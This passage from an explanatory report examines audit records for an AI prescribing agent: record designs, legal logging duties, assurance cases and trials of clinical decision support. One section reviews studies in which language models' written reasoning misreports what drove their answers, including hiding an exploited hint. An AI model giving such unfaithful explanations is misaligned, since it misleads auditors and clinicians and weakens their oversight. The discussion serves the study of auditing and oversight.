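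The clock has to run independently of the policy engine, because AgenticRei denies everything when it fails. If the engine stopped at 13:00, even confirmed doses would be blocked. The hospital can check the clock on a test system by switching off the engine while an untreated patient is on the list and seeing whether a doctor's phone rings before the deadline.

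## Recording reasons so that a decision can be audited

Checking each action in advance prevents some mistakes, but people have to investigate the rest afterwards. To do this they need an audit record, a stored account of each decision. The reader may be a safety officer, a court's expert or a nurse who has just come on shift, and the patient's file, the rules and the agent's software may have changed since the decision.

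### What an auditor needs

| The auditor must reconstruct | A question from the hospital |
|---|---|
| The facts the agent believed, and their sources | Who reported that the allergy test was negative? |
| The options it considered | Did it consider doxycycline at all? |
| The arguments, and what became of each | What defeated the argument against amoxicillin? |
| The norms in force | Which version of the penicillin ban applied that morning? |
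| The duties the decision created | Did the agent have to tell anyone? |
| The people who could have overruled it | Which doctor could have stopped it, and did the agent ask? |

The record should contain a copy of each fact as the agent had it, not a link to the patient's file. Sterling's example from drug-test billing in Arizona shows why. David has been abstinent for over 90 days, which entitles him to three definitive drug tests in 90 days. He takes one on 23 March, and it is negative. On 26 March a cheaper preliminary test detects opioids, so the clinic orders another definitive test. But the relapse has reset David's status to one definitive test every seven days, so the state programme won't pay for it. A billing clerk who still has the old status on screen approves the test. An auditor who looks up David's status a month later finds the reset, which the clerk never saw, and may conclude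 that the clerk ignored it.

The record should also list separately anything that the agent assumed because a fact was missing, such as "no other allergy".

The last row of the table covers changes to the rules as well as single decisions. Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern from financial services in which a company introduces an agent as decision support and then gradually relaxes its confirmation requirements. Eventually the agent acts alone under controls designed for a cautious trial, and no team can work out who authorised this. A hospital can avoid this by recording who approved each change to a rule, and when.

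### The record for amoxicillin

Suppose the laboratory reports a negative allergy test at 10:12, and a nurse confirms at 10:14 that the result belongs to this patient. At 10:15, before it contacts the pharmacy, the agent chooses amoxicillin. Its record might look like this, with invented reference numbers:

```
decision    D-0417, 10:15, prescribing agent: amoxicillin
options     amoxicillin, doxycycline

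facts       F1  pneumonia                         doctor, 10:00
            F2  penicillin allergy on record      patient record
            F3  allergy test negative             laboratory, 10:12
            F4  result belongs to this patient    ward nurse, 10:14
assumed     no other allergy                      none on record

arguments   A1  give amoxicillin        (F1)      accepted
            A2  withhold amoxicillin    (F2)      rejected, A3 attacks it
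            D1  give doxycycline        (F2)      rejected, A3 attacks it
            A3  patient not allergic    (F3)      accepted, no attacker
            A4  result may be another patient's   withdrawn because of F4

norms       r1  allergy on record: no penicillin  blocked by r3
            r3  negative test: lifts the ban      applied because of F3
            N1  start treatment by 14:00          in force, not yet met
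            N2  release no unconfirmed dose       in force

new duties  none
overrule    duty doctor, not consulted
rule base   version 12, approved by the drug committee
```

A nurse who asks "why not doxycycline?" can get the answer in four steps:

1. Doxycycline is among the options, so the agent did consider it.
2. The only argument for it was D1, which relied on the recorded allergy.
3. The agent rejected D1 because A3 attacked it.
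4. A3 relied on the negative test, which came from the laboratory at 10:12.

The only reason to prefer doxycycline was the allergy, and a later test for it was negative. The record contains no argument that doxycycline would harm the patient, so an explanation that called it "unsuitable" would be wrong.

Rule r3 lifted the ban because of F3. N2 still stops the agent from releasing the amoxicillin until the pharmacy confirms the dose.

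This second answer is available only because the record includes a norm that had no effect. If the agent logged only the duties that bound it at 10:15, the penicillin ban would be missing, and the log would look the same as one from a hospital that never had a ban. Similarly, "new duties: none" is better than a blank, which could also mean that the program failed to record new duties.

### Deontic explanations

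Van Berkel uses the term "deontic explanation" for an explanation, in defeasible reasoning about norms, of why a norm does or does not apply. His method generates explanatory arguments with a system of proof rules, then uses formal argumentation to build the explanation from them.

A deontic explanation of the penicillin ban needs four items: the norm that would have applied (r1), the fact that triggered r1 (F2), the norm that blocked r1 (r3), and the fact that triggered r3 (F3). It should leave out N1 and N2, which have no bearing on the ban. With two hundred norms in force, a printout of everything the agent derived would be accurate but unusable.

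When two duties conflict, the explanation must also include the duty the agent did not fulfil. Suppose an agent must give a dose by 14:00 but is forbidden to give an unconfirmed dose. If it holds an unconfirmed dose past 14:00, the explanation "the dose was unconfirmed" is true but makes the missed deadline look like an oversight. A complete explanation also cites the deadline and the ranking that put the ban above it.

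A program can produce such explanations by filling in templates from the record. A language model would write more fluently but could add a reason that isn't in the record, so the hospital should display the record entries next to the model's text.

### AgenticRei

The policy engine in AgenticRei writes a record whenever it permits or refuses an action. The record contains the rule that matched, the time the check took, the issuers of any credentials, and a hash of the rule base. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. An auditor can therefore tell which version of the rules was in force at 10:15. The auditor cannot recover the rules from the hash, so the hospital has to keep a copy of every version. The hospital should also check that the hash covers the drug list, because moving a drug out of the class "penicillins"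 changes decisions without changing any rule.

The record contains the names of attributes but not their values. An auditor could see that the engine consulted the allergy test, but not that the test was negative. This keeps some patient data out of the log, but Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that fully reproducing a decision would also require logging the facts prepared for each request.

The log is append-only, meaning the program adds entries and never changes old ones. But it is not tamper-evident, so a person with access to the file could alter an entry without leaving a trace. A common remedy is to store a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

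AgenticRei also checks only the action that the agent proposes. It could identify the rule that permitted the release of amoxicillin, but it could not explain why doxycycline was not chosen, because it was never given doxycycline to check.

### TRACE

In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a stricter rule. An agentic system may not make a lasting change of state, such as storing a memory, clearing a plan or updating an obligation, until there is a typed record (a form with fixed, named fields) that contains a verdict. The basic form has 33 fields, including the claim, its premises, the evidence and its credibility, attacks on the claim, what is missing, and what would repair it.

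In one illustration, a rescue controller wants to send a boat through a flooded channel to four stranded residents. A forecasting model gives the plan a success score of 0.92 but also flags the situation as unlike those it can predict reliably. The record marks the claim that the channel is passable as deferred and lists what is missing, a current view of the channel. A drone finds debris there. A new record marks the route as rejected and links to the old one, and the boat takes a longer route. Because the old record remains unchanged, an auditor can tell what the controller knew at each point. The numbers are invented for teaching.

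Programs that use the records must also treat a missing or unreadable record as a reason not to act, and must write back what they did. They must treat the verdict as advice about whether a claim is well supported, not as authority to act on it. A cautious hospital could therefore withhold a drug on the basis of a record that would satisfy a less cautious one.

None of the 33 fields is reserved for the norms in force or the duties created. The policy version field refers to the policy TRACE uses to score claims, not to the hospital's rules. Each record also covers a single claim, so the comparison between two drugs would be spread over several records.

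TRACE's checks test whether the fields are consistent, not whether they are true. Chang and Chang accept that a writer that invents evidence can pass every check. They leave the most important test to future work, which would give two identical agents the same tasks for several weeks, with one storing memories only through TRACE and the other storing them freely. They state in advance that the schema is "an archive, not an instrument" if the first agent makes no fewer errors than the second.

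### Agentic Redux

In the Agentic Redux architecture, language-model agents propose changes and a central program decides on them. Every decision adds one entry to a ledger. The entry contains a reference number, the time, the proposed action, and whether the program approved it, rejected it or escalated it to a person. If the program didn't approve the action, the entry also includes the failed condition and a message.

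Sterling proves that each decision produces exactly one entry, that no other step writes to the ledger, and that entries never change. With an ordinary log, by contrast, a decision goes unrecorded if a developer forgets one call to the logging function. The proofs cover a mathematical model of the system, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs. He also discloses that a language model generated about 90 per cent of the proof appendix and that he caught errors in earlier versions. A hospital should have someone independent check the proofs before it relies on them.

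The ledger is least informative about approvals. Sterling's overview describes the program as logging the new state with proof that all conditions hold, but in the formal definition the reason field is empty when the program approves an action. The entry for the amoxicillin would amount to "release amoxicillin, approved". An auditor can recover the facts by replaying every approved action in order from the initial state, if the hospital has kept the same version of the program, but this doesn't recover the agent's reasons for proposing amoxicillin.

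The ledger records only part of the reason for a refusal, because the program stops at the first condition that fails. If a proposed release breaks three rules, only one appears in the ledger.

A person can overrule the program, even in ways that break the conditions, but has to enter the decision in the same format. The model assumes that all activity stops until that person decides. A hospital would need to limit the pause to one patient, or a single slow reply could hold up the whole ward.

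The three designs cover different parts of what the auditor needs:

| Needed for the audit | AgenticRei | TRACE | Agentic Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts believed | Names without values | Yes, with sources | By replaying the ledger |
| Options considered | Only the proposed action | In separate records | Only proposed actions |
| Arguments and their fate | The matching rule | Yes | One failed condition, for refusals |
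| Norms in force | Hash of the rule base | No field of its own | Not in the entry |
| Duties created | In a separate component | No field of its own | Not in the entry |
| Who could overrule | Issuers of credentials presented | Approvals, where required | Human decisions, once made |

The developer of the prescribing agent could combine these approaches by keeping the full record shown earlier for each choice of drug, identifying the rules with AgenticRei's hash, and having a single program write every entry, as in Agentic Redux.

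### Did the recorded reasons produce the action?

A detailed record is of little use to an auditor if the reasons it lists did not influence the action. This is the main objection to relying on such records, and how serious it is depends on what made the choice.

When a logic program chooses the drug, the record is a copy of the intermediate results from which the program derived its choice. An auditor can check this by running the same version of the program on the recorded facts. The recorded reasons are the ones the program used, even if the facts were false or a fault elsewhere released a different drug.

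When a language model picks amoxicillin and then explains why, the explanation is not guaranteed to describe what led to the choice. The model may have picked amoxicillin because it came first in the list, and then cited the negative test because a good explanation would include it.

Several studies suggest that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Chang and Chang review work on "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that these explanations can misreport what drives the answer. The same year, Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answer can stay the same when researchers cut short or corrupt its written reasoning, which suggests that the answer didn't always depend on it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when models trained to reason by reinforcement learning exploited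 a hint, they mentioned it in their visible reasoning less than half the time.

These results come from models of 2025 or earlier, so a buyer should ask for tests of the model in the product. The results also don't rule out internal reasoning in models. Chang and Chang acknowledge evidence that models represent states of the world and plan ahead, but argue that models don't expose this structure in a form anyone can check.

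AgenticRei and Agentic Redux avoid part of the problem because an ordinary program decides whether the action may go ahead. Their records reliably show why the program allowed a release, but not why the model proposed it. An auditor can use them to check compliance with the ban on unconfirmed doses, but can't use them to answer "why not doxycycline?", which is a question about the model's choice.

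TRACE is more exposed to unreliable records, because language models may fill in many of its fields, and tests by Wei and colleagues showed that models can keep poor records. Chang and Chang reply that the model only proposes entries and that other checks then test them. Those checks can catch an inconsistent reason, but they will miss an invented one that fits everything else.

They also suggest a way to test explanations from outside. Removing the decisive evidence should change the verdict, but rewording or reordering the evidence should not. A hospital could run its model on 100 cases that include a negative allergy test, then on the same cases with that result removed. If the model chose amoxicillin equally often in both, the test result was probably not its reason, even if every explanation cited it. This comparison shows how the model tends to behave, but it can't establish what happened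 in one decision at 10:15.

The safer design therefore uses the logic to choose the drug and the language model only to read notes or suggest options. If the hospital lets a model choose, the record should keep the model's explanation in a separate field, labelled as the model's own statement, so that an investigator doesn't mistake it for a trace of the decision.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk and monitor the system once it is in use. Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

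These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, such as medical devices, so it would probably apply to the prescribing agent. The supplier should confirm the classification in writing.

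The Act requires a log of events but not a record of arguments. A log with the time, the inputs and the drug released might satisfy it and still leave an auditor unable to explain the choice. Six months is also a short time for a hospital to keep logs, since a patient may complain much later. The hospital should keep old versions of the rule base for as long as it keeps the records that refer to them.

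### Records as evidence in an assurance case

Engineers of safety-critical systems use an assurance case, also called a safety case, to present their overall argument that a system is safe. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes an assurance case in terms of claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. The case comes at the end of a process that includes analysing hazards, setting safety requirements, and verifying that the system meets them. Readers use it to decide whether the system may go into service.

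An assurance case and an agent's record contain arguments about different things. In *Argument Representation for Dependable Computer-Based Systems*, Gurr distinguishes the arguments a decision-support system (his example is PROforma) offers for its advice from the arguments engineers offer to certify a system. "Give amoxicillin, because the test was negative" is of the first kind, and "this agent is safe enough for the ward" is of the second. An agent can produce thousands of well-formed arguments about drugs without any of them showing that the agent is safe.

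The agent's records can, however, serve as evidence for some of the engineers' claims:

| Claim in the assurance case | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the hazards | Hazard analysis by clinicians and engineers |
| The rules deal with each hazard | Clinicians' review of what the rules imply |
| The program follows the rules | Proofs, tests, and audit records from use |
| The agent's facts are usually right | A sample of audit records compared with their sources |

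Simple statistics show how far such evidence goes. Suppose that each decision has the same independent chance p of breaking a rule, and that n decisions contain no breach. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95 per cent level satisfies:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

After 3,000 decisions without a breach, the hospital can claim a breach rate below about one in 1,000, which is still far above the one in a billion that some safety-critical systems have to meet. The claim also covers only breaches that the records could reveal. If the laboratory mixed up two patients and the nurse missed it, the record of the resulting decision would show no breach. For this reason, the check in the last row of the table requires somebody to compare records with the original sources.

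A single record can also disprove a claim in the case, such as the claim that the agent never releases a penicillin based on another patient's test. The engineers then have to revise both the system and the case.

Records of compliance help least with flaws in the requirements, where accidents are most likely to originate. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They trace all modern aircraft failures to requirements that didn't deal with the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not deal adequately with a fault in a single sensor. A prescribing agent could follow every rule it was given and still harm patients because a rule is missing.

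Drawing an assurance case as a diagram lets a reader see at once which claims support which, but Gurr observes that such notations give little help in judging whether the support is any good. Gurr shows part of a diagram from a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. In it, the claim that the changeover would not endanger air traffic rests on claims that the team had identified the hazards and put measures in place against them.

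The hospital can still use its records to look for missing rules. It can search for decisions that a doctor overruled, cases in which no argument survived, and assumptions that later turned out to be false, because the rules may not cover those situations. If doctors keep replacing amoxicillin for patients with poor kidney function, for example, the committee probably needs a rule about kidneys, even though the agent broke none of the rules it had.

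## Measuring whether explicit arguments make decisions safer

Evidence that explicit arguments prevent harm has to come mostly from medicine, where John Fox's group and its partners have tested decision-support systems with clinicians since the 1990s. The clinician reads the system's advice and makes the decision, whereas the prescribing agent would act by itself. The trials are therefore most relevant when a person still checks the agent, such as when a doctor answers a referral.

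### Choosing drugs in general practice

*Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (Walton, Gierl and colleagues, 1997) compared the same advice with and without reasons. Fox counts the program, CAPSULE, among the earliest PROforma applications. Forty-two general practitioners in Oxfordshire each prescribed for 36 simulated cases constructed from real consultations. They saw an alphabetical list of drugs for 12 cases, a short list of recommended drugs with the best at the top for another 12, and the same short list with reasons they could open for the remaining 12. In this crossover design, every doctor works under every condition, so differences between doctors largely cancel out.

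| Median result | Alphabetical list | Recommendations | Recommendations with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | 50% | 36% | 35% |
| Prescribing score, out of 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

The recommendations improved prescribing, but the explanations made no measurable difference. Seventeen of the 42 doctors never opened one, although it took only one keystroke, and only five of the 41 doctors interviewed found them helpful. The explanations also gave little detail, for example that a drug was generic and recommended but relatively expensive. The result is therefore evidence against short, optional explanations rather than against arguments in general.

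A design fault affects both comparisons that involve the reasons. The researchers divided the cases into three sets and meant to use each set equally often in each condition. Instead, the ratio was 4:1:1 for doctors who saw reasons, 1:2:3 for those who saw only recommendations and 1:3:2 for those who saw the alphabetical list. If the first set was harder than the others, this imbalance could have hidden a benefit of the reasons. Walton and colleagues analysed the problem further and concluded that it had not biased the trial. In their pilot study, doctors ignored a cheaper drug in 20 per cent of cases with recommendations alone and 12 per cent with reasons, but the main experiment did not reproduce this gap.

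Neither measure in the table measures harm. The first measures cost. The second awards up to four points for the choice of drug, two for the dose and two for the duration, according to how closely each matches an expert panel's choice. A safe drug far down the panel's list earns one point and an unsafe drug earns none, so going from safe to unsafe lowers the score by the same amount as going from first choice to second.

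### Assessing suspected breast cancer

Patkar, Hurt and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services*, came closer to measuring safety. They tested TADS, a PROforma system for clinics that examine, scan and if necessary biopsy a patient in one visit. Twenty-four breast clinicians from the south-east of England, out of 36 approached, each took five simulated patients through the clinic with the system's advice and five without it. They made four decisions for each patient, on the genetic risk, the type of scan, the type of biopsy and what to do next. An expert panel defined the correct decisions and judged which deviations could harm a patient.

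| Patients with at least one deviation | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Any deviation | 60 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| A deviation that could harm the patient | 16 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| A potentially harmful deviation, after which the patient was discharged | 10 of 120 | 1 of 120 |

The potentially harmful deviations included failing to biopsy a lump because the scan looked normal. The last row matters most because a colleague would probably not see a discharged patient again in time to correct the mistake.

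These effects are large, but 120 patients is a small sample for estimating how often a rare event occurs. If we treat the patients as independent, one harmful deviation is still compatible with a true rate of about 4 per cent. Patkar and colleagues call their results "indicative rather than definitive" pending a full randomised trial.

### Genetic risk, leukaemia and team meetings

*Computer support for interpreting family histories of breast and ovarian cancer* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 2000) reports another crossover experiment with simulated cases, which compared two types of computer program for managing inherited cancer risk. The participants came from a random sample of 100 general practitioners in Buckinghamshire. *Computer support for recording and interpreting family histories* (Emery, Walton and colleagues, 1999) describes an earlier study in which 15 general practitioners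 were filmed and interviewed about using such a program in simulated consultations. This kind of study can show how doctors use a program, but not how many errors it prevents.

In 2005, Bury and colleagues published a study of LISA, a web-based system that helps doctors with chemotherapy doses for children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Dosing suits a safety trial because a wrong dose is easier to identify than a poor choice between acceptable drugs. Fox lists both LISA and the genetic risk program among his group's successes but gives no figures for either. A buyer would need to get the error rates from the original papers.

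Another system advises the teams of specialists who meet to plan a patient's breast cancer treatment. According to Fox, a 2012 study by Patkar and colleagues showed that the system's recommendations complied with best practice significantly more often than the team's own decisions. That comparison doesn't show whether teams decide better when they use the system. A team may also have a good reason to depart from a guideline, such as the patient's wishes. It also isn't certain how much the meetings themselves help patients, since *Cancer Multidisciplinary Team Meetings* (Patkar, Acosta and colleagues, 2011) reports concerns that good evidence of their overall impact is scarce.

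### Simulated cases and real patients

Researchers use simulated cases so that every clinician can see the same patient and nobody gets hurt. Patkar and colleagues cite earlier research in which performance on simulated cases predicted performance in practice. They also note that their simulation required clinicians without the advice to look at all the relevant data and make every decision. Busy clinicians sometimes do neither, so advice could help more in a real clinic than it did in the trial.

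CAPSULE may also help less in practice than it did in the trial. The experts in the prescribing trial considered how well a drug had worked for the patient before and which drug the patient preferred. CAPSULE could reproduce their decisions only when it had the same information, which general practice computers did not record at the time, so a real installation would have given worse advice.

Clinicians in a trial also use the system because the researchers asked them to. COGENT, a randomised trial in general practices in the north of England, tested computerised guidelines for asthma and angina in ordinary use. *Ethical issues in implementation research* reports that the system had no significant effect on prescribing, other aspects of care or patients' quality of life, and that doctors seldom used it. COGENT is not on Fox's list of PROforma trials, so it doesn't count against the language,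 but it shows how a system can fail to improve care when its users are free to ignore it.

Even in real clinics, following a guideline does not always prevent harm. The enforcement studies have a similar limitation, since a lower rate of rule violations protects patients only if the rules themselves protect them. To measure how much harm was avoided, researchers would have to follow patients and record wrong drugs, allergic reactions, delayed treatments and deaths.

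### The claim of 16 successful trials

In *The CREDO stack*, Fox writes that a recent review identified 16 trials "showing performance superior to that of clinicians", all in peer-reviewed medical journals. The review is *OpenClinical.net* (Fox, South and colleagues, 2020), a short report about a website for publishing computerised guidelines. It lists 16 applications in a table, with references for most, but gives no results, search method or criteria for including studies.

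The table doesn't support the claim as Fox words it. One entry is an internal report and another a PhD thesis. A third, on genetic counselling, is a qualitative evaluation according to its title, and the title of a fourth describes only the development of a model for diagnosing low blood sodium. The two trials with published figures above compared clinicians who had advice with clinicians who did not, so they did not show a program outperforming clinicians. Wyatt describes the same 16 more cautiously, as published studies showing clinical benefit, some of them randomised trials.

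A list of successes is also hard to interpret without the total number of trials. Fox states in an earlier overview that all trials of PROforma applications up to then had shown measurable benefits. Patkar and colleagues cite a systematic review in which systems for managing diseases improved clinicians' compliance with guidelines in 23 of 37 randomised trials, or 62 per cent. If each of 16 trials had an independent 62 per cent chance of success, all 16 would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. PROforma systems may be much better than average, but the list may also have left out unsuccessful studies, or its studies may have used easier tests.

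Without inclusion criteria, a reader can't tell which studies the list should have included. For instance, *The GRAIDS Trial* (Emery, Morris and colleagues, 2007) tested decision support for inherited cancer risk in a randomised trial in primary care. It isn't in the table, perhaps because it used different software.

Fox designed PROforma and co-authored at least seven of the 16 studies. The organisation that employed him and several of the prescribing researchers was developing CAPSULE commercially, as their paper discloses. The 2020 report declares no competing interests, but a separate note identifies Fox as founder and director of Deontics, a medical AI company. It is normal for designers to run the first trials of their own system. These interests are a reason to want independent replications, but they don't make the results false.

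A buyer could begin with the stroke trial in the table, in which Ranta and colleagues randomised groups of primary care patients. Its design is closer to real use than that of the simulated trials, although the table lists its subject as adherence to guidelines. Evaluations of the language itself, such as the blood-pressure project by Sutton and colleagues, didn't measure the effect on patients, so they can't show whether explicit arguments make decisions safer.

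### Which part of the system helped?

A decision-support system can improve decisions in ways unrelated to arguments. It reminds people to make a decision, displays the guideline, sets out the patient's data clearly and marks the recommended option. The timing of this support may also matter. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) reports a benefit from suggesting diagnoses early.

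The breast cancer trial rules out some of these explanations. Clinicians without the advice used the same program, saw the same patient data and had to choose from a list of options at the same four points, so a clearer layout or a reminder to decide can't account for the difference. But the researchers switched on everything else together: green ticks and red crosses next to the options, arguments for and against each one, and links to the evidence. Clinicians could therefore have done just as well by following the ticks without opening any of the arguments.

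The genetic risk study compared two complete programs. If the programs differ in several respects, that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the arguments either. Of the five studies, only the prescribing trial varied the reasons alone, and it found no effect.

Walton and colleagues discuss two earlier findings that may help explain this. In one study, adding references to the medical literature made doctors only slightly more likely to follow a computer's suggestions. Other evidence suggested that advice is more convincing when its explanation appears alongside it rather than behind a button. If so, a new trial should show the arguments on the screen from the start. However, the aim should not be to convince the reader, because an argument for the wrong drug can also be convincing.

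When an agent acts alone, there is no one for its arguments to persuade at the moment of decision. Suppose a developer wrote the hospital's rules once as arguments and once as ordinary if-statements, and both programs chose the same drug in every case. They would cause the same harm on the first day. Any safety benefit would have to come later, from pharmacists finding mistakes in the rules, developers changing them correctly, or doctors making better decisions when the agent refers a case to them. A trial therefore has to include people doing those tasks.

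### When the advice is wrong

Neither the prescribing trial nor the breast cancer trial could measure over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. In both, the developers had built the program to match the expert panel's decisions exactly on the test cases, and clinicians were marked against those same decisions. A participant who accepted every recommendation without thinking would have got a perfect score for agreeing with the experts.

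Arguments could reduce over-reliance on an agent's recommendations or increase it. Suppose the prescribing agent refers a case to a doctor and recommends amoxicillin, but the laboratory has filed another patient's negative allergy test under this patient's name. A doctor who sees only "amoxicillin" has little to check. If the screen also shows "not allergic, because the test at 10:12 was negative", the doctor may look up the test and notice the wrong date of birth, or may find the reason so reassuring that they accept the recommendation without checking.

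Whether explicit arguments help people catch an error also depends on the type of error. Readers can spot a false fact when an argument states it. If the system is missing a rule about poor kidney function, however, none of its arguments will mention kidneys, so readers won't see the gap there. A neat list of reasons may also make the advice look more complete than it is. An experiment that tests only one type of error could therefore give misleading results about the others.

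### A test that would separate the effects

A hospital or research group could test the effect of arguments with simulated cases:

1. Pharmacists and doctors judge cases under four conditions: no advice, a recommendation alone, the same recommendation with its arguments, and the same recommendation with general drug information of the same length. The last condition shows whether the arguments help only because people slow down to read.
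2. Each case appears equally often under each condition, which avoids the fault in the prescribing trial.
3. The researchers make a known share of the recommendations wrong, say one in ten. They use false facts, missing rules and wrong rankings, and report the results for each separately. Participants know that the advice can be wrong but not how often.
4. A panel that had no part in writing the rules decides the correct answer to each case. It also rates how much harm each wrong choice would do, without knowing which condition produced it.
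5. The researchers count the wrong recommendations that people catch, the correct ones that they reject, and the harm that would follow.

In this invented example, clinicians judge 1,000 recommendations under each of two conditions, and 100 of each 1,000 are wrong. Clinicians who reject a wrong recommendation always choose the right drug instead. Following a wrong recommendation harms one patient in two, and rejecting a correct one harms one in 30.

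| | Recommendation alone | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught, of 100 | 40 | 30 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, of 900 | 90 | 30 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 850 | 900 |
| Patients harmed | 60/2 + 90/30 = 33 | 70/2 + 30/30 = 36 |

In this example, the arguments make people more willing to follow both good and bad advice. The share of correct decisions rises from 85 to 90 per cent, but three more patients are harmed. Researchers who measured only agreement with experts would judge the arguments a success.

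The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. If the agent made mistakes in only 1 per cent of cases and people behaved as before, 1,000 recommendations would include 10 wrong ones and 990 correct ones:

```
recommendation alone   6/2 + 99/30  =  6.3 patients harmed
with arguments         7/2 + 33/30  =  4.6 patients harmed
```

Now the arguments reduce harm. With these figures, the two conditions produce equal harm at an error rate of about 4.3 per cent. The hospital therefore needs to estimate its agent's real error rate, which it can do by comparing a sample of audit records with their sources. It should also run the test at more than one error rate if it can, because people who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them.

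A test of this size would be too small, because the difference between catching 40 and 30 errors out of 100 could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 350 wrong recommendations under each condition. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, that means 3,500 recommendations per condition, or 70 clinicians judging 50 each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because each clinician's decisions tend to resemble one another.

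Researchers can't plant errors in the treatment of real patients. If the arguments did well in simulation, the next step would be to randomly assign wards so that staff on some see the arguments and staff on others see only the recommendations, and then to compare harm to patients. The researchers should also log how often staff read the arguments. Otherwise, if harm didn't fall, they couldn't tell whether the arguments were unhelpful or staff hadn't read them.
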